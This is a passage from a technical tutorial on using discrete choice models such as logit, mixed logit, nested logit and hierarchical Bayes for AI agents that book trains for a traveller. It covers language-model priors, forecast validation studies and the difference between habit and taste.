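The posterior estimate lies between what the person's own choices suggest and the population average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. For a single coefficient, the formula is

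estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × population mean, with w = s² / (s² + τ²)

where s² is the squared standard error of the estimate from the person's own choices and τ² is the variance between people. As the record grows, s² shrinks and the person's own choices take over. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the version for many coefficients at once. The formula is exact for a linear model with normal errors and approximate for logit.

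Suppose that travellers, instead of being of two types, value an hour according to a normal distribution with the same mean, €18, and standard deviation, €6. An unusual delegator picks B on 70% of trips, which on its own would imply that an hour is worth about €37. The most probable value for this delegator is €21 after ten bookings, €27 after forty and €31 after a hundred. If the fast train cost €30 more and saved an hour, an agent with forty bookings would still choose the slow train, while the delegator would prefer the fast one more often than not.

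Yet the agent is reasoning correctly. In such a population, a traveller who picks B on seven of their first ten trips is much more likely to be an ordinary person whose choices happened to fall that way than one of the few who value an hour at €37. Shrinkage reduces the average error over all delegators but increases it for the unusual ones, who may never find out why their agent keeps booking trains they wouldn't have picked.

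How much these priors help depends on assumptions that a developer can easily overlook. According to *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024), tighter priors on Σ pull individuals' estimates more strongly towards the group, and the effect fades as each person's data accumulate. *Estimating the Mixed Logit Model by Maximum Simulated Likelihood and Hierarchical Bayes* compares several priors for Σ and reports that the choice strongly affects the estimates. The assumed shape of the population also matters. A normal distribution has a single peak, so if travellers fall into two camps at €12 and €24, it puts the most weight near €18, where there is nobody. Scaccia and Marcucci warn that an unsuitable distribution can seriously bias the results, and they propose a mixture of several normal distributions. For coefficients that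 can only be positive, the usual choice is a lognormal distribution, which *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses in applying mixed logit to language-model training.

Liu and Zhang tested whether shrinkage makes predictions of real purchases less accurate. They used the records of 98 shoppers who repeatedly chose among four brands of yogurt, and predicted each shopper's last three purchases from the earlier ones. A single logit model for everyone got 48% right, and hierarchical Bayes got 74.5%. They also tried TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of synthetic tables, which takes a record as input and predicts without any fitting. Its best version got 77.2%. Hierarchical Bayes did better for shoppers with at most ten purchases (62% against 57%) and for those with more than forty (95% against 92%), while TabPFN did better for the shoppers in between.

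Liu and Zhang suggest that TabPFN gained in the middle range because shrinkage there distorts the estimates for atypical consumers. The evidence for this is thin. The overall lead is eight of 294 purchases, and Liu and Zhang picked the winner from 37 versions by its score on those same purchases. Five shoppers account for about 91% of the gap in log-likelihood. If the normal distribution caused this distortion, hierarchical Bayes with a more flexible population should have done better, but it did slightly worse. Treating shoppers as individuals mattered far more than the choice of method, since it added 27 points and the switch to TabPFN added fewer than three.

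### Where the starting beliefs come from

A new booking service has no data from earlier travellers. Its developer could start with an uninformed prior, centred on zero for every coefficient, which treats high fares as equally likely to attract travellers or deter them. The developer could also survey some travellers and fit a hierarchical model, or get the prior from a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about how people travel and shop.

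Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, test the third option against the other two. It would be no use to ask a language model for a coefficient, because coefficients have no natural units. They ask instead for amounts of money, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and convert the answers. The price coefficient is set by convention, so that a difference in price of one standard deviation changes utility by 1. Suppose train fares have a standard deviation of €20. The price coefficient is then −1/20, or −0.05 per euro. If the language model states that an hour is worth €24, the time coefficient is

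−0.05 × 24/60 = −0.02 per minute.

The language model supplies only the ratio between these two coefficients for the hurried traveller. The convention sets their absolute size, which reflects how noisy the traveller's choices are. If fares on another route varied twice as much, the same answer from the language model would give coefficients of −0.025 and −0.01, and the agent would expect the same traveller to choose more erratically.

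The converted coefficients become the mean of a normal prior. The prior's standard deviation is 1 for every coefficient, after each attribute is rescaled by its own standard deviation. This prior is so broad that it leaves a 16% probability that the traveller prefers to pay more. But the agent updates it by Bayes' rule, and a broad prior changes quickly once the agent observes the traveller's real choices.

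Arcanjo and colleagues tried this on seven datasets. The London dataset records real trips, and the other six come from surveys with hypothetical choices. In each dataset, they held out 100 people and predicted their choices before seeing any of those choices. The language model, Qwen3-32B, received a short profile of each person, including facts such as age and income. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly. "Direct prediction" means that the language model estimates each option's probability without a choice model. The last column shows the results of a hierarchical Bayes model that used the same personal facts and was fitted to all the other respondents, who numbered between 284 and 1,204 depending on the dataset.

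| Choice | Uninformed prior | Direct prediction | Language-model prior | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26 | 57 | 63 | 70 |
| London trips | 22 | 44 | 62 | 78 |
| Cars, United States | 34 | 48 | 52 | 64 |
| Cars, China | 36 | 42 | 44 | 50 |
| Electric or petrol car | 49 | 49 | 54 | 66 |
| Beer | 35 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| Credit cards | 51 | 56 | 63 | 75 |

The language-model prior did better than the uninformed prior on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, somewhat overstate the improvement because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there. Direct prediction was never significantly better than the language-model prior and was up to 18 points worse. Hierarchical Bayes was still ahead on all seven datasets, though the difference was not significant for beer.

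To estimate how large a survey the language model could replace, Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models to surveys of increasing size and noted when these overtook the language-model prior. They scored both by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the method gave to the option the person chose. A forecast of 0.55 for the chosen option scores 0.60, and a forecast of 0.05 scores 3.0, so log-loss heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. By this measure, overtaking the prior took a survey of between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset. By accuracy, it took at most about 6 people, except for beer, where it took about 65. The lowest log-loss figure, for Chinese car buyers, is not much of a success for the language-model prior, which scored worse there than the uninformed one and beat only hierarchical models fitted to so few people that they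 were badly overconfident.

The language model contributed mostly general knowledge of the task. Without the personal profile, the prior did about as well on most datasets, and significantly better on credit cards. The clearest exception was London, where the profile raised accuracy from 47% to 62%. The London profile included whether the person had a driving licence and whether their household had a car, both of which limit how someone can travel.

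The language model was worst at judging its own uncertainty. On the Swiss data, Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each amount and used that range to set the spread of the prior. They had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the agent learned as fast as it did with the fixed spread. With the original ranges, log-loss fell from 0.88 to 0.84 over a person's first six choices, compared with 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed spread. They also tried asking the model eight times and using the variation between its answers, but the resulting spread was still far too narrow.

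Such overconfidence would serve a thrifty traveller badly. Suppose the language model puts the value of an hour at €24 with a standard deviation of €1, and the traveller then picks B on 16 of 40 trips, as someone who values an hour at €12 would. The agent's estimate falls only to €23.70. With a standard deviation of €16, it falls to about €14. A developer should therefore take the central estimate from the language model and the spread from another source, ideally other people's choices. When Arcanjo and colleagues combined the language model's averages with the covariance matrix from the full survey, the agent learned faster on six of the seven datasets. But even a survey of 25 people gave averages at least as good as the language model's, as measured by log-loss, so a developer who can survey a few dozen people should do so.

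### Keeping the choice model outside the language model

An agent built on a language model also has to act on its prior. The easy way is to write the prior into the prompt (for example, "this traveller picks the fast train 62% of the time") and let the language model decide. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) found in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* that this can waste most of what the agent has learned.

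The experiment simulated 50 users, each with habits in ten domains, such as travel and finance. For each request, an agent picked one of six tools in the relevant domain, then learned whether it was the one the user wanted. Nine requests in ten gave no hint of the right tool, and the rest named it. A simple statistical learner (a bandit algorithm, not a logit model) estimated each user's preferences from this feedback. One agent put these estimates into the language model's prompt as percentages. In another, a separate program picked the learner's top tool, and the language model only checked whether the request named a different one.

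With Qwen3-30B as the language model, the first agent was right on 26% of new requests and the second on 46%. With GPT-5.2, they were right on 35% and 47%. Gan and colleagues then tried four ways of presenting the estimates to Qwen3-30B, including raw counts and an explicit instruction to pick the top tool unless the request named another. When requests named no tool, the model picked something other than the top tool in 61% to 87% of cases. It was right 41% to 46% of the time when it followed the estimate and only 12% to 17% when it didn't. The explicit instruction didn't fix this, since the model still departed from the estimate 69% of the time, and it made the model worse at following requests that did name a tool.

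The simulation favours the separate program because most requests contained nothing for a language model to interpret. Gan and colleagues also tried having more requests describe what the right tool could do without naming it. The program was still slightly ahead when a third of the ordinary requests had such hints. When all of them did, the program was right 63% of the time, compared with 94% for an agent that simply showed the language model the user's recent choices. The program checked only whether a request named a tool and ignored the rest of the text.

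Other evidence is mixed. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, a language model that read a person's choices and predicted the next one was never significantly better than a choice model updated on the same choices, and it was up to 17 points worse. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, a language model that read 13 choices predicted about as well as a fitted model. Language models can evidently learn from a short, tidy record, and newer ones may follow a stated prior more faithfully than Qwen3-30B. But a few lines of code will pick the option with the highest probability every time, and a person can check the numbers they produce.

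For train bookings, a sensible approach is to have the language model interpret the traveller's message and ordinary code compute the choice model's utilities and probabilities. If the traveller mentions a heavy suitcase, for example, the language model can increase the choice model's penalty for each change of train on this trip. This approach uses the hints that Gan and colleagues' program discarded, and the language model doesn't have to weigh the choice model's probabilities against its own judgment of which train is good. Because the language model may misread the message, the agent should log each adjustment along with the booking.

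### Choosing a model

The choice depends mostly on how many other people's records the developer has, and on how long the delegator's own record is.

A plain logit model, with one set of coefficients, is suitable when the developer has data on only a handful of people and can hardly estimate how tastes vary. It also suits a delegator with several hundred varied choices, because other people's choices add little if the delegator's tastes haven't changed. Between these extremes, using one model for everybody gives up too much, as the 48% for yogurt shows.

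A latent class model assumes a small number of types, each with its own coefficients, and estimates the coefficients and the size of each type from population data. The hurried and thrifty travellers form such a model. Latent class models are easy to update and to explain to the delegator, and they work well if people do come in types. But they can't represent anyone outside the range of their types. As the traveller who values an hour at €37 made more choices, the probability of the hurried type would rise, and the estimate would approach €24 but never exceed it. With a normal distribution for the population, the estimate would keep rising past €24.

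Mixed logit, estimated by hierarchical Bayes, is the best default for a personal agent once the developer has choices from a few dozen people and the options have a manageable number of attributes. It gives a full posterior for each person, which the agent needs to decide whether to act or ask. If the estimates cluster, the developer can switch to a mixture of normals. Estimating the population distribution is slow but happens only once. The developer can ship a few thousand draws from that distribution with the agent, which then reweights them after each booking using Woerman's method, so the traveller's record can stay on their device. Until the survey exists, a language-model prior with a wide spread can stand in for it.

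Flexible machine-learning models are worth considering when the developer has data on thousands of people and detailed information about each. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, keep the utility formula but use a neural network or a set of decision trees to predict each person's coefficients from characteristics such as age and car ownership. This helps most with a new delegator, for whom a basic mixed logit can offer only the population distribution. On London trips, their best model had a test loss of 0.67, against 0.84 for a plain logit and 0.81 for an unrestricted decision-tree model, but neither of those two models received personal characteristics. On Swiss intercity travel, an unrestricted decision-tree model came within 0.01 of the best result, also without personal characteristics. Arcanjo and colleagues found a similar contrast with hierarchical Bayes: adding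 personal characteristics raised accuracy by seven points in London and by two in Switzerland. Developers should therefore check whether characteristics predict tastes in their own data before building a model that relies on them.

In Liu and Zhang's test, a pretrained network such as TabPFN took about 4 seconds, against 70 for hierarchical Bayes. But it has no taste coefficients, so nobody can read off how much it estimates an hour is worth to the traveller. With hierarchical Bayes, a delegator who sees "€21 an hour" in their agent's settings can correct it to €37 on the first day, instead of waiting a hundred bookings for the agent to learn it.

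## Predicting choices in situations the person has not faced

An agent that has learned from forty bookings will soon face a list of trains that matches none of them. How far it can rely on its estimates depends on what is new. The list might combine familiar attributes in an unfamiliar way, such as a €50 fare with a 110-minute journey. It might include two trains that closely resemble each other. One of the trains might have an attribute the agent has not seen before, such as a change of trains halfway. Or the choice might be of a different kind or have much higher stakes, such as booking a €900 flight.

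A new mix of known attributes is the easiest case to predict, because a logit model puts values on euros and minutes. An agent that had instead learned a separate value for each train would have no prediction for a new one. The €50 train, D, takes 110 minutes, so its utility is −0.05 × 50 − 0.02 × 110 = −4.7, slightly above B's −4.8. When the person chooses among all three trains, the model gives D a probability of 0.38, B 0.34 and A 0.28.

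This works only if the coefficients measure what they appear to measure. Suppose every fast train in the record had a quiet carriage. Some of the traveller's apparent taste for speed may then be a taste for quiet, in which case the model will undervalue a slow train with a quiet carriage. Similarly, Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, point out that Boston families who seem to choose a school for its racial make-up may be choosing it for its reputation or a safe neighbourhood. A model that confuses such attributes can still predict well as long as they keep occurring together.

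### The same train listed twice

The next difficulty is what economists call the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour and should still drive half the time, but a logit model that counts red and blue buses as separate options gives driving and each colour of bus a probability of one third.

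The same thing happens if a second seller lists train B at the same fare. Plain logit cuts A's probability from 0.45 to 0.29 and raises the combined probability of the two B listings from 0.55 to 0.71, though the trains are the same as before. This happens because plain logit treats errors as independent across options. Whatever the model leaves out about train B, such as its station or its seats, is the same whoever sells the ticket, so the two listings should share one error.

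B still ranks above A, but an agent that uses the probabilities to decide whether to buy or ask would be too sure that the traveller would choose B over A. The duplicate also distorts learning. In the earlier example, five bookings of A lowered the weight on a value of time of €24 an hour from 0.80 to 0.49. If each list had shown B twice, plain logit would have lowered the weight to 0.37, because the traveller would seem to have turned down two fast trains each time instead of one.

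Nested logit repairs this by putting similar options into groups, called nests, and letting errors within a nest be correlated. It gives each nest a utility of its own:

W = λ ln Σ exp(V(j)/λ)

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The model applies the logit formula to the nests, using W, and then to the options inside a nest, using V/λ. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the errors in the nest are independent and the model reduces to plain logit. As λ approaches 0, the errors become identical.

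If A is in its own nest and both B listings share another, the shared nest has a utility of −4.8 + 0.69λ. A's probability rises from 0.29 at λ = 1 to 0.37 at λ = 0.5 and 0.43 at λ = 0.1, and it returns to 0.45 as λ approaches 0.

An agent doesn't need nested logit for exact duplicates, since it can match the train numbers and keep the cheaper offer. Nests are useful for near-duplicates, such as a train that leaves ten minutes after B at almost the same fare. But the developer has to estimate λ from occasions when similar trains appeared together. With only one train in each nest, λ drops out of the formula, so a record in which two fast trains were never offered together contains no information about it. The developer also has to choose the nests, which is hard when a train resembles one alternative in speed and another in departure time.

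Mixed logit needs no fixed groups, because similar options become more or less attractive together as tastes vary. Suppose the traveller is in a hurry on half of their trips and picks B with probability 0.95, and on the other half picks it with probability 0.15. The average is still 0.55. A second listing of B now lowers A's probability only to 0.38, because the traveller mostly picks A on trips when they have little interest in a fast train. This only partly corrects the prediction, and it works only if tastes vary from trip to trip. If they vary only between people, mixed logit doesn't help here, because once the agent knows this traveller's coefficients, its predictions for that traveller follow plain logit.

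### Attributes and purchases with no history

Suppose every train in the record was direct, and the agent now finds train E, which costs €40 and takes 90 minutes but involves a change. The record can't show what the traveller would pay to avoid changing, because an attribute that is the same for every option cancels out of the logit formula. If the agent leaves the change out of the model, it is assuming that a change costs the traveller nothing. E then looks like train B at €20 less, and the model gives it a probability of 0.73 against B. The traveller may hate changing trains. (If trains with a change were on earlier lists and the traveller never took one, the record does contain evidence, and the agent should use it.)

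Higher stakes cause a different kind of error. Suppose the traveller is choosing between an 18-hour flight abroad for €700 and a 14-hour flight for €900. At €24 an hour, the four hours saved are worth €96, so the cheaper flight is better by €104, or 5.2 units of utility. The train coefficients give a probability of 0.99 that the traveller chooses it.

That figure deserves little trust. The coefficients come from fares of at most €60 and journeys of at most three and a half hours, and they imply that an extra euro matters as much at €900 as at €40. The model also leaves out more of the differences between flights than between trains, such as airline, baggage and arrival time. If the errors are five times as large for flights as for trains, the probability of choosing the cheaper flight falls to 0.74, even with the same value of time. For choices less similar to trains, such as hotels, travel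 time may not be an attribute, and only the traveller's sensitivity to price might carry over.

### Forecasts checked against later events

Economists have occasionally been able to compare a choice model's predictions with what people did after their options changed. McFadden's forecast for BART is the best-known case. McFadden (2002) reports in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that his team surveyed commuters in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. The prediction for BART was almost exact, but the predictions for other ways of getting to work were less accurate.

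| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Car pool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The team overestimated people's willingness to walk, as mentioned earlier, and the model's treatment of similar options may have added to the error. They used plain logit, in which a new rail line takes passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their shares. If BART drew more heavily on bus passengers, the model would predict too many people on buses and too few driving alone, which are the errors in the table. McFadden does not give this explanation, and the mistake about walking could also have inflated the bus forecast.

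In the reverse case, an option disappears, as when a hospital closes. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, studied six American hospitals closed by an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy. They fitted eight logit models to admissions from before each disaster, then predicted what share of the closed hospital's patients each remaining hospital would receive, which gave 94 shares to check.

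All eight models underestimated the shares of hospitals that received many of the displaced patients. When a hospital received 20% of them, a model that let preferences differ freely between narrow groups of patients predicted about 15% on average. The models predicted too few patients at nearby hospitals and too many at distant ones. One likely reason is that people who had used the closed hospital disliked travelling more than their neighbours did, a difference that age, diagnosis and postcode didn't reveal. When Raval and colleagues let preferences about travel time vary between patients, as in mixed logit, the underestimation of large shares shrank by 20 to 25%.

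The rest of the error had other sources, at least in New York. After Sandy closed NYU's hospital, one model predicted that Lenox Hill Hospital would receive 7% of the displaced patients, but it received 20%. Lenox Hill had welcomed NYU's doctors, and NYU's regular doctors made 45% of their later admissions there. The models had no information about who patients' doctors were, so this error could have occurred even if patients' tastes had not changed.

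Raval and colleagues give an example in which plain logit makes a wrong prediction because the data don't record each patient's doctor. Half of the patients in an area have a doctor who sends 40% of them to a hospital that later closes, 30% to hospital A and 30% to hospital B. The other half have a doctor who sends 60% to the hospital that closes, 40% to B and none to A. Plain logit, fitted only to the totals, predicts that A will receive 30% of the displaced patients. It receives 20%, because most of the displaced patients have the doctor who never uses A. The same problem can arise when predicting a traveller's choices from past trips. If their usual train is cancelled, they are likely to want another train with the features that made them choose the first, even if those features aren't in the record.

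The models that predicted individual patients' choices best were no better at predicting where patients would go overall. A personal agent books one ticket at a time, so individual predictions matter more for it, and detailed information about patients did improve those predictions.

In Boston, the choice models did better than the forecast as a whole. In 2014, the city changed which public schools each family could apply to. The average applicant to K1, a kindergarten year before compulsory schooling, gained three schools, lost sixteen and kept nine. Pathak and Shi published their forecasts before families chose, so they could not adjust the models to fit the outcome. They compared logit models with a simple rule under which, apart from priorities such as a sibling's school, families prefer schools with better test results and break ties by distance.

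One forecast was a child's chance of getting into a highly rated school, for each of 14 neighbourhoods. The table gives the error in percentage points, combined across the neighbourhoods. K2 is the first compulsory year.

| Method | K1 | K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, forecast applicants | 13 | 15 |
| Simple rule, forecast applicants | 26 | 13 |
| Logit, actual applicants | 5 | 12 |
| Simple rule, actual applicants | 22 | 22 |
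| Logit refitted to the new choices, actual applicants | 7 | 13 |

For K2, the logit model at first did slightly worse than the simple rule, mainly because the forecast of who would apply was inaccurate. More children than expected moved up from K1, fewer new ones applied, and a new language test reduced the number eligible for English-learner programmes. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants instead, the logit model did clearly better than the simple rule for both years. Refitting it to the new choices did not improve it further, which suggests that tastes had hardly changed.

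This was a fairly easy test, though, because the reform mostly took schools away, and 93% of K1 applicants' first choices under the new rules had also been open to them under the old ones. A stable pattern across a city doesn't make individuals easy to predict. Even with the actual applicants, the logit model mispredicted the first choices of 54% of K1 applicants, and refitting it lowered that only to 49%.

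Mixed logit did no better than plain logit in Boston, but letting tastes for travel vary between patients improved predictions of hospital choice. The data may partly explain the difference. Pathak and Shi knew the walking distance from nearly every child's home to every school, while Raval and colleagues had to measure travel time from the centre of each patient's postcode area. The more an analyst measures, the less variation in choices is left to attribute to unexplained differences in taste.

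A booking agent can get a traveller's choice wrong because its inputs are wrong. When it books today's train, it can read the fares from the screen and ask who is paying. But to predict what the traveller will want next month, it has to forecast the fares, the free seats and the purpose of each trip, and an error in any of these could easily outweigh an error in the value the traveller places on an hour.

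### From one domain to another

A flexible machine-learning model may predict better than a choice model on familiar lists and worse on unfamiliar ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 earlier papers. The subjects had stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery, called its certainty equivalent. Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one group and used it to predict the answers of another.

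The two economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which also distorts probabilities and treats gains and losses separately. The two machine-learning methods were kernel regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Within a single group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's.

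The order changed when the methods predicted choices in a group they had not been fitted to. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group itself. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes transferred as well as prospect theory, but its worst errors were much larger. The gap narrowed when the methods were fitted to three groups instead of one.

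The trouble came more from new lotteries than from new people. In one of the papers, subjects in 30 countries had valued nearly identical lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on those countries alone, the methods' errors were indistinguishable. Differences in taste between countries hurt every method equally, while a change in the options requires a method to extrapolate.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a subject who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Both expected utility and a decision tree can fit that answer perfectly. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of one tenth and $10 otherwise, and the subject values it at $11. Expected utility predicts a little under $11. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts $3, even though the lottery pays at least $10.

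A study of hospital choices provides a partial check on this result. In *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (2021), Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson found that machine-learning methods still predicted better than traditional models after the disasters, but by a smaller margin. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, also cautions that more studies are needed to establish how widely the lottery result holds.

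These findings suggest that an agent should keep a utility formula when the lists change often, even if a more flexible method predicts slightly better on the old ones. They offer much less support for using train bookings to choose a hotel, because all 44 groups valued lotteries with the same three attributes (two prizes and a probability).

### A procedure for unfamiliar choices

The agent should first merge duplicate listings and check whether the record covers every attribute that differs between the remaining options. If it does, the agent can measure how far the new choice lies from the record by how uncertain it is about the difference in utility. For two options, the variance of that difference is

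Σ Σ x(i) x(j) S(i, j)

where x(i) is the difference between the options in attribute i, and S(i, j) is the posterior covariance of coefficients i and j. The variance is small for comparisons like those the traveller has already made and large for combinations that the record says little about. If the uncertainties about the coefficients are independent, it is just the sum of (x(i) × standard deviation of coefficient i)².

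Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01 for the price coefficient and 0.005 for the time coefficient. The difference in utility between trains A and B is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Between the two flights, it is 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If the agent averages the choice probability over this uncertainty instead of using only the best estimates, the predicted probability that the person chooses the cheaper flight falls from 0.99 to 0.96.

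That is still too confident, because the calculation assumes the logit model for trains holds for flights. The developer can correct for this by dividing all the utilities by a number larger than 1, which has the same effect as assuming larger errors. Dividing by five, for example, gives the 0.74 calculated earlier.

The right number has to come from past experience with unfamiliar choices. A developer with data on many kinds of purchase can fit the model to one kind, predict another, and see how much the utilities must shrink before options given a probability of 0.8 are chosen about 80% of the time. The method of Andrews and colleagues adds a guarantee about the size of future errors. If the observed domains and the new one are all random draws from the same source, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of past transfer errors will contain the next one with a probability of at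 least

1.9 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) − 1

where n is the number of domains and the model learns from one at a time. With their 44 groups, this comes to 81%. With ten kinds of purchase, it is only 55%. The guarantee also weakens if the new domain may come from a different source. If the data from any domain could be up to twice or half as likely under the new source as under the old one, it falls from 81% to 70% for 44 domains, even after the developer reweights the past errors to allow for the difference. An agent making its first hotel booking for someone therefore has good reason to be unsure, however many trains it has booked.

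If an attribute is absent from a person's past choices, the agent should give its coefficient a wide distribution, not set it to zero. The best source for that distribution is other travellers' choices. Suppose that avoiding a change is worth €20 to the average traveller, with a standard deviation of €20, and that this value has a correlation of 0.6 with the value travellers place on their time. This traveller values time at €24 an hour, one standard deviation above the population average of €18. If both values are normally distributed, the agent should expect avoiding a change to be worth 20 + 0.6 × 20 = €32 to this traveller, with a standard deviation of €16.

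Train E is €20 cheaper than B and takes equally long, but once the change of trains is counted, it looks €12 worse on average instead of €20 better. The probability that the traveller picks E over B falls from 0.73 to 0.37. There is still a 23% chance that this traveller minds a change so little that E is the better train for them, and an agent might well find out by asking, "Would you change trains once to save €20?" McFadden reports that economists now forecast demand for new products much better because they ask people well-structured hypothetical questions of this kind. If there are no data from other travellers, the agent can fall back on a language-model prior with a wide spread.

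Once the traveller has chosen, the agent should add the number of changes to the record. For older bookings, it should enter zero changes only if it knows the trains were direct. Otherwise it will estimate the new coefficient partly from guesses recorded as facts.

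## Separating habit from taste

Suppose two companies, X and Y, run trains on the traveller's route at the same times and fares, and the traveller has taken X on nearly every trip for months. The traveller may prefer X. Or they may take X because they took it last time, and would take Y just as regularly if they had started with it. The bookings look much the same in both cases. The difference matters once an agent does the booking, because some reasons for repeating a choice then disappear.

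In a hypothetical city, half the travellers pick company X on 90% of their trips and the other half pick it on 10%, whatever they chose last time. A traveller's next choice matches the previous one with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In a second city, nobody prefers either company, but everyone repeats their last choice 82% of the time. Each company has half the market in both cities. An analyst who saw only two trips per traveller could not tell the cities apart, because each possible pair of choices is as common in one city as in the other.

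A strike at X would help tell the two cities apart. Suppose some travellers used X on their last trip before the strike and have to use Y during it. In the first city, 82% of them return to X on their first trip after it ends, compared with only 18% in the second. In the second city, the share using X then rises to 30% on the next trip and 37% on the one after. Longer records help even without a strike. If a traveller takes X and then Y, the third trip is equally likely to be with either company in the first city, but has an 82% chance of being with Y in the second.

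### True and spurious state dependence

In econometrics, state dependence is the effect of a past choice on the next one, and heterogeneity is lasting differences between people. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes true from spurious state dependence. It is true if the experience itself changes the preferences, prices or constraints that a person faces later, so that an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently. It is spurious if people differ in lasting ways that the analyst hasn't measured, and past choices predict later ones only because both reflect those differences.

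Heckman explains the difference with urns. If each person draws from an urn with their own mix of red and black balls and always puts the ball back, past draws help to predict later ones but don't affect them. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red makes later reds more likely. Heckman also describes urns in which someone swaps a random portion of the balls after every draw, whatever its colour. Draws close together then tend to match, although none influences another. A traveller who spends three months on a project next to X's station would produce a similar record. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) warns that persistent circumstances, true state dependence and changing types of people can all look like stable taste.

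An analyst who ignores differences between people will find habit where there is none. In the first city, no trip affects any other, yet a traveller whose last trip was with X has an 82% chance of taking X next, compared with 18% for a traveller whose last trip was with Y. Heckman found that both habit and personal differences affected the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, past work made later work more likely even after a very general allowance for personal differences, but methods that controlled poorly for those differences "dramatically overstate" the effect. A personal agent studies only one person, but if it takes its starting estimate of habit from other travellers' records, it inherits any mistake the developer made in analysing them.

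### Adding the last choice to the logit model

The usual way to represent habit is to add a term for the previous choice to an option's utility:

V(j) = price and time terms + γ × (1 if j was the last choice, otherwise 0)

A positive γ makes a repeat more likely. For the traveller choosing between train A (€40, 150 minutes) and train B (€60, 90 minutes), a γ of 0.5 raises B's utility lead from 0.2 to 0.7 after a trip on B, and the probability of choosing B from 0.55 to 0.67. After a trip on A, B is 0.3 behind and its probability is 0.43. At 0.05 units of utility per euro, the habit is worth €10. Over many trips, the traveller takes B 56% of the time, compared with 55% without the habit, so the habit affects the order of the bookings but barely changes the totals. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) allows a separate γ for each option, which would suit a traveller who has grown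 attached to one train but not to others.

Habit also makes repeated choices weaker evidence of how much the traveller values time, because each choice is partly a result of the one before. In the earlier example, five bookings of A in a row lowered the weight on a value of time of €24 an hour from 0.80 to 0.49. If γ is 0.5 and the trip before those five was also on A, the weight falls only to 0.58.

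### Habit in margarine and orange juice

Most of the evidence on γ comes from grocery purchases. *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) fitted this model to the purchases of 429 households that bought margarine and 355 that bought orange juice, allowing each household its own tastes and its own γ. The estimates of γ could still have included differences in taste that the model failed to capture. If the model assumes that tastes are normally distributed, this can happen when some households love a brand and others dislike it, because the model then can't explain without habit why so many people always buy the same thing.

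They therefore used a mixture of five normal distributions. Adding the habit term still greatly improved the fit, by 74 log points for margarine and 94 for orange juice on a measure that penalizes extra parameters. Using ten distributions brought no improvement.

Dubé and colleagues also shuffled each household's shopping trips into a random order and fitted the model again. Shuffling removes any effect of the last purchase while preserving lasting tastes. On the shuffled data, the model fitted about as well with a habit term as without one, which is strong evidence that γ was not reflecting fixed tastes.

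An agent can run the same kind of check on one person. Suppose a traveller has made 40 bookings, and 32 of the 39 after the first were with the same company as the booking before. If the traveller chose X 36 times and Y four times, shuffling the bookings would produce about 32 repeats anyway, so there is no sign of habit. If they chose each company 20 times, shuffling would produce about 19 repeats, and fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would reach 32. Something must then link one trip to the next, although it could be a three-month project as easily as a habit.

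Dubé and colleagues used discounts to test whether persistent circumstances explain repeat purchases. A household's private reasons for favouring a brand this month are unrelated to the shop's price cuts. If those reasons caused the repeats, a household that switched brands only to get a discount should go back afterwards. But households were about as loyal to a brand they had last bought on discount as to one they had bought at full price, though for margarine their loyalty was slightly weaker after a discount.

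Two further tests checked whether people repeated purchases to avoid searching or because they were still learning about products. If people were avoiding search, a shop display for a rival brand should weaken loyalty, because it makes the rival easier to find. For orange juice, displays raised sales of the displayed brand but left the loyalty effect almost unchanged. If people were still learning, loyalty should have faded as they gained experience with a brand, but it did not. Dubé and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits genuine loyalty better than search or learning. For the median household, loyalty was worth 28% of the average price for margarine and 21% for orange juice. For a quarter of households, it was worth at least 75% for margarine and 41% for orange juice.

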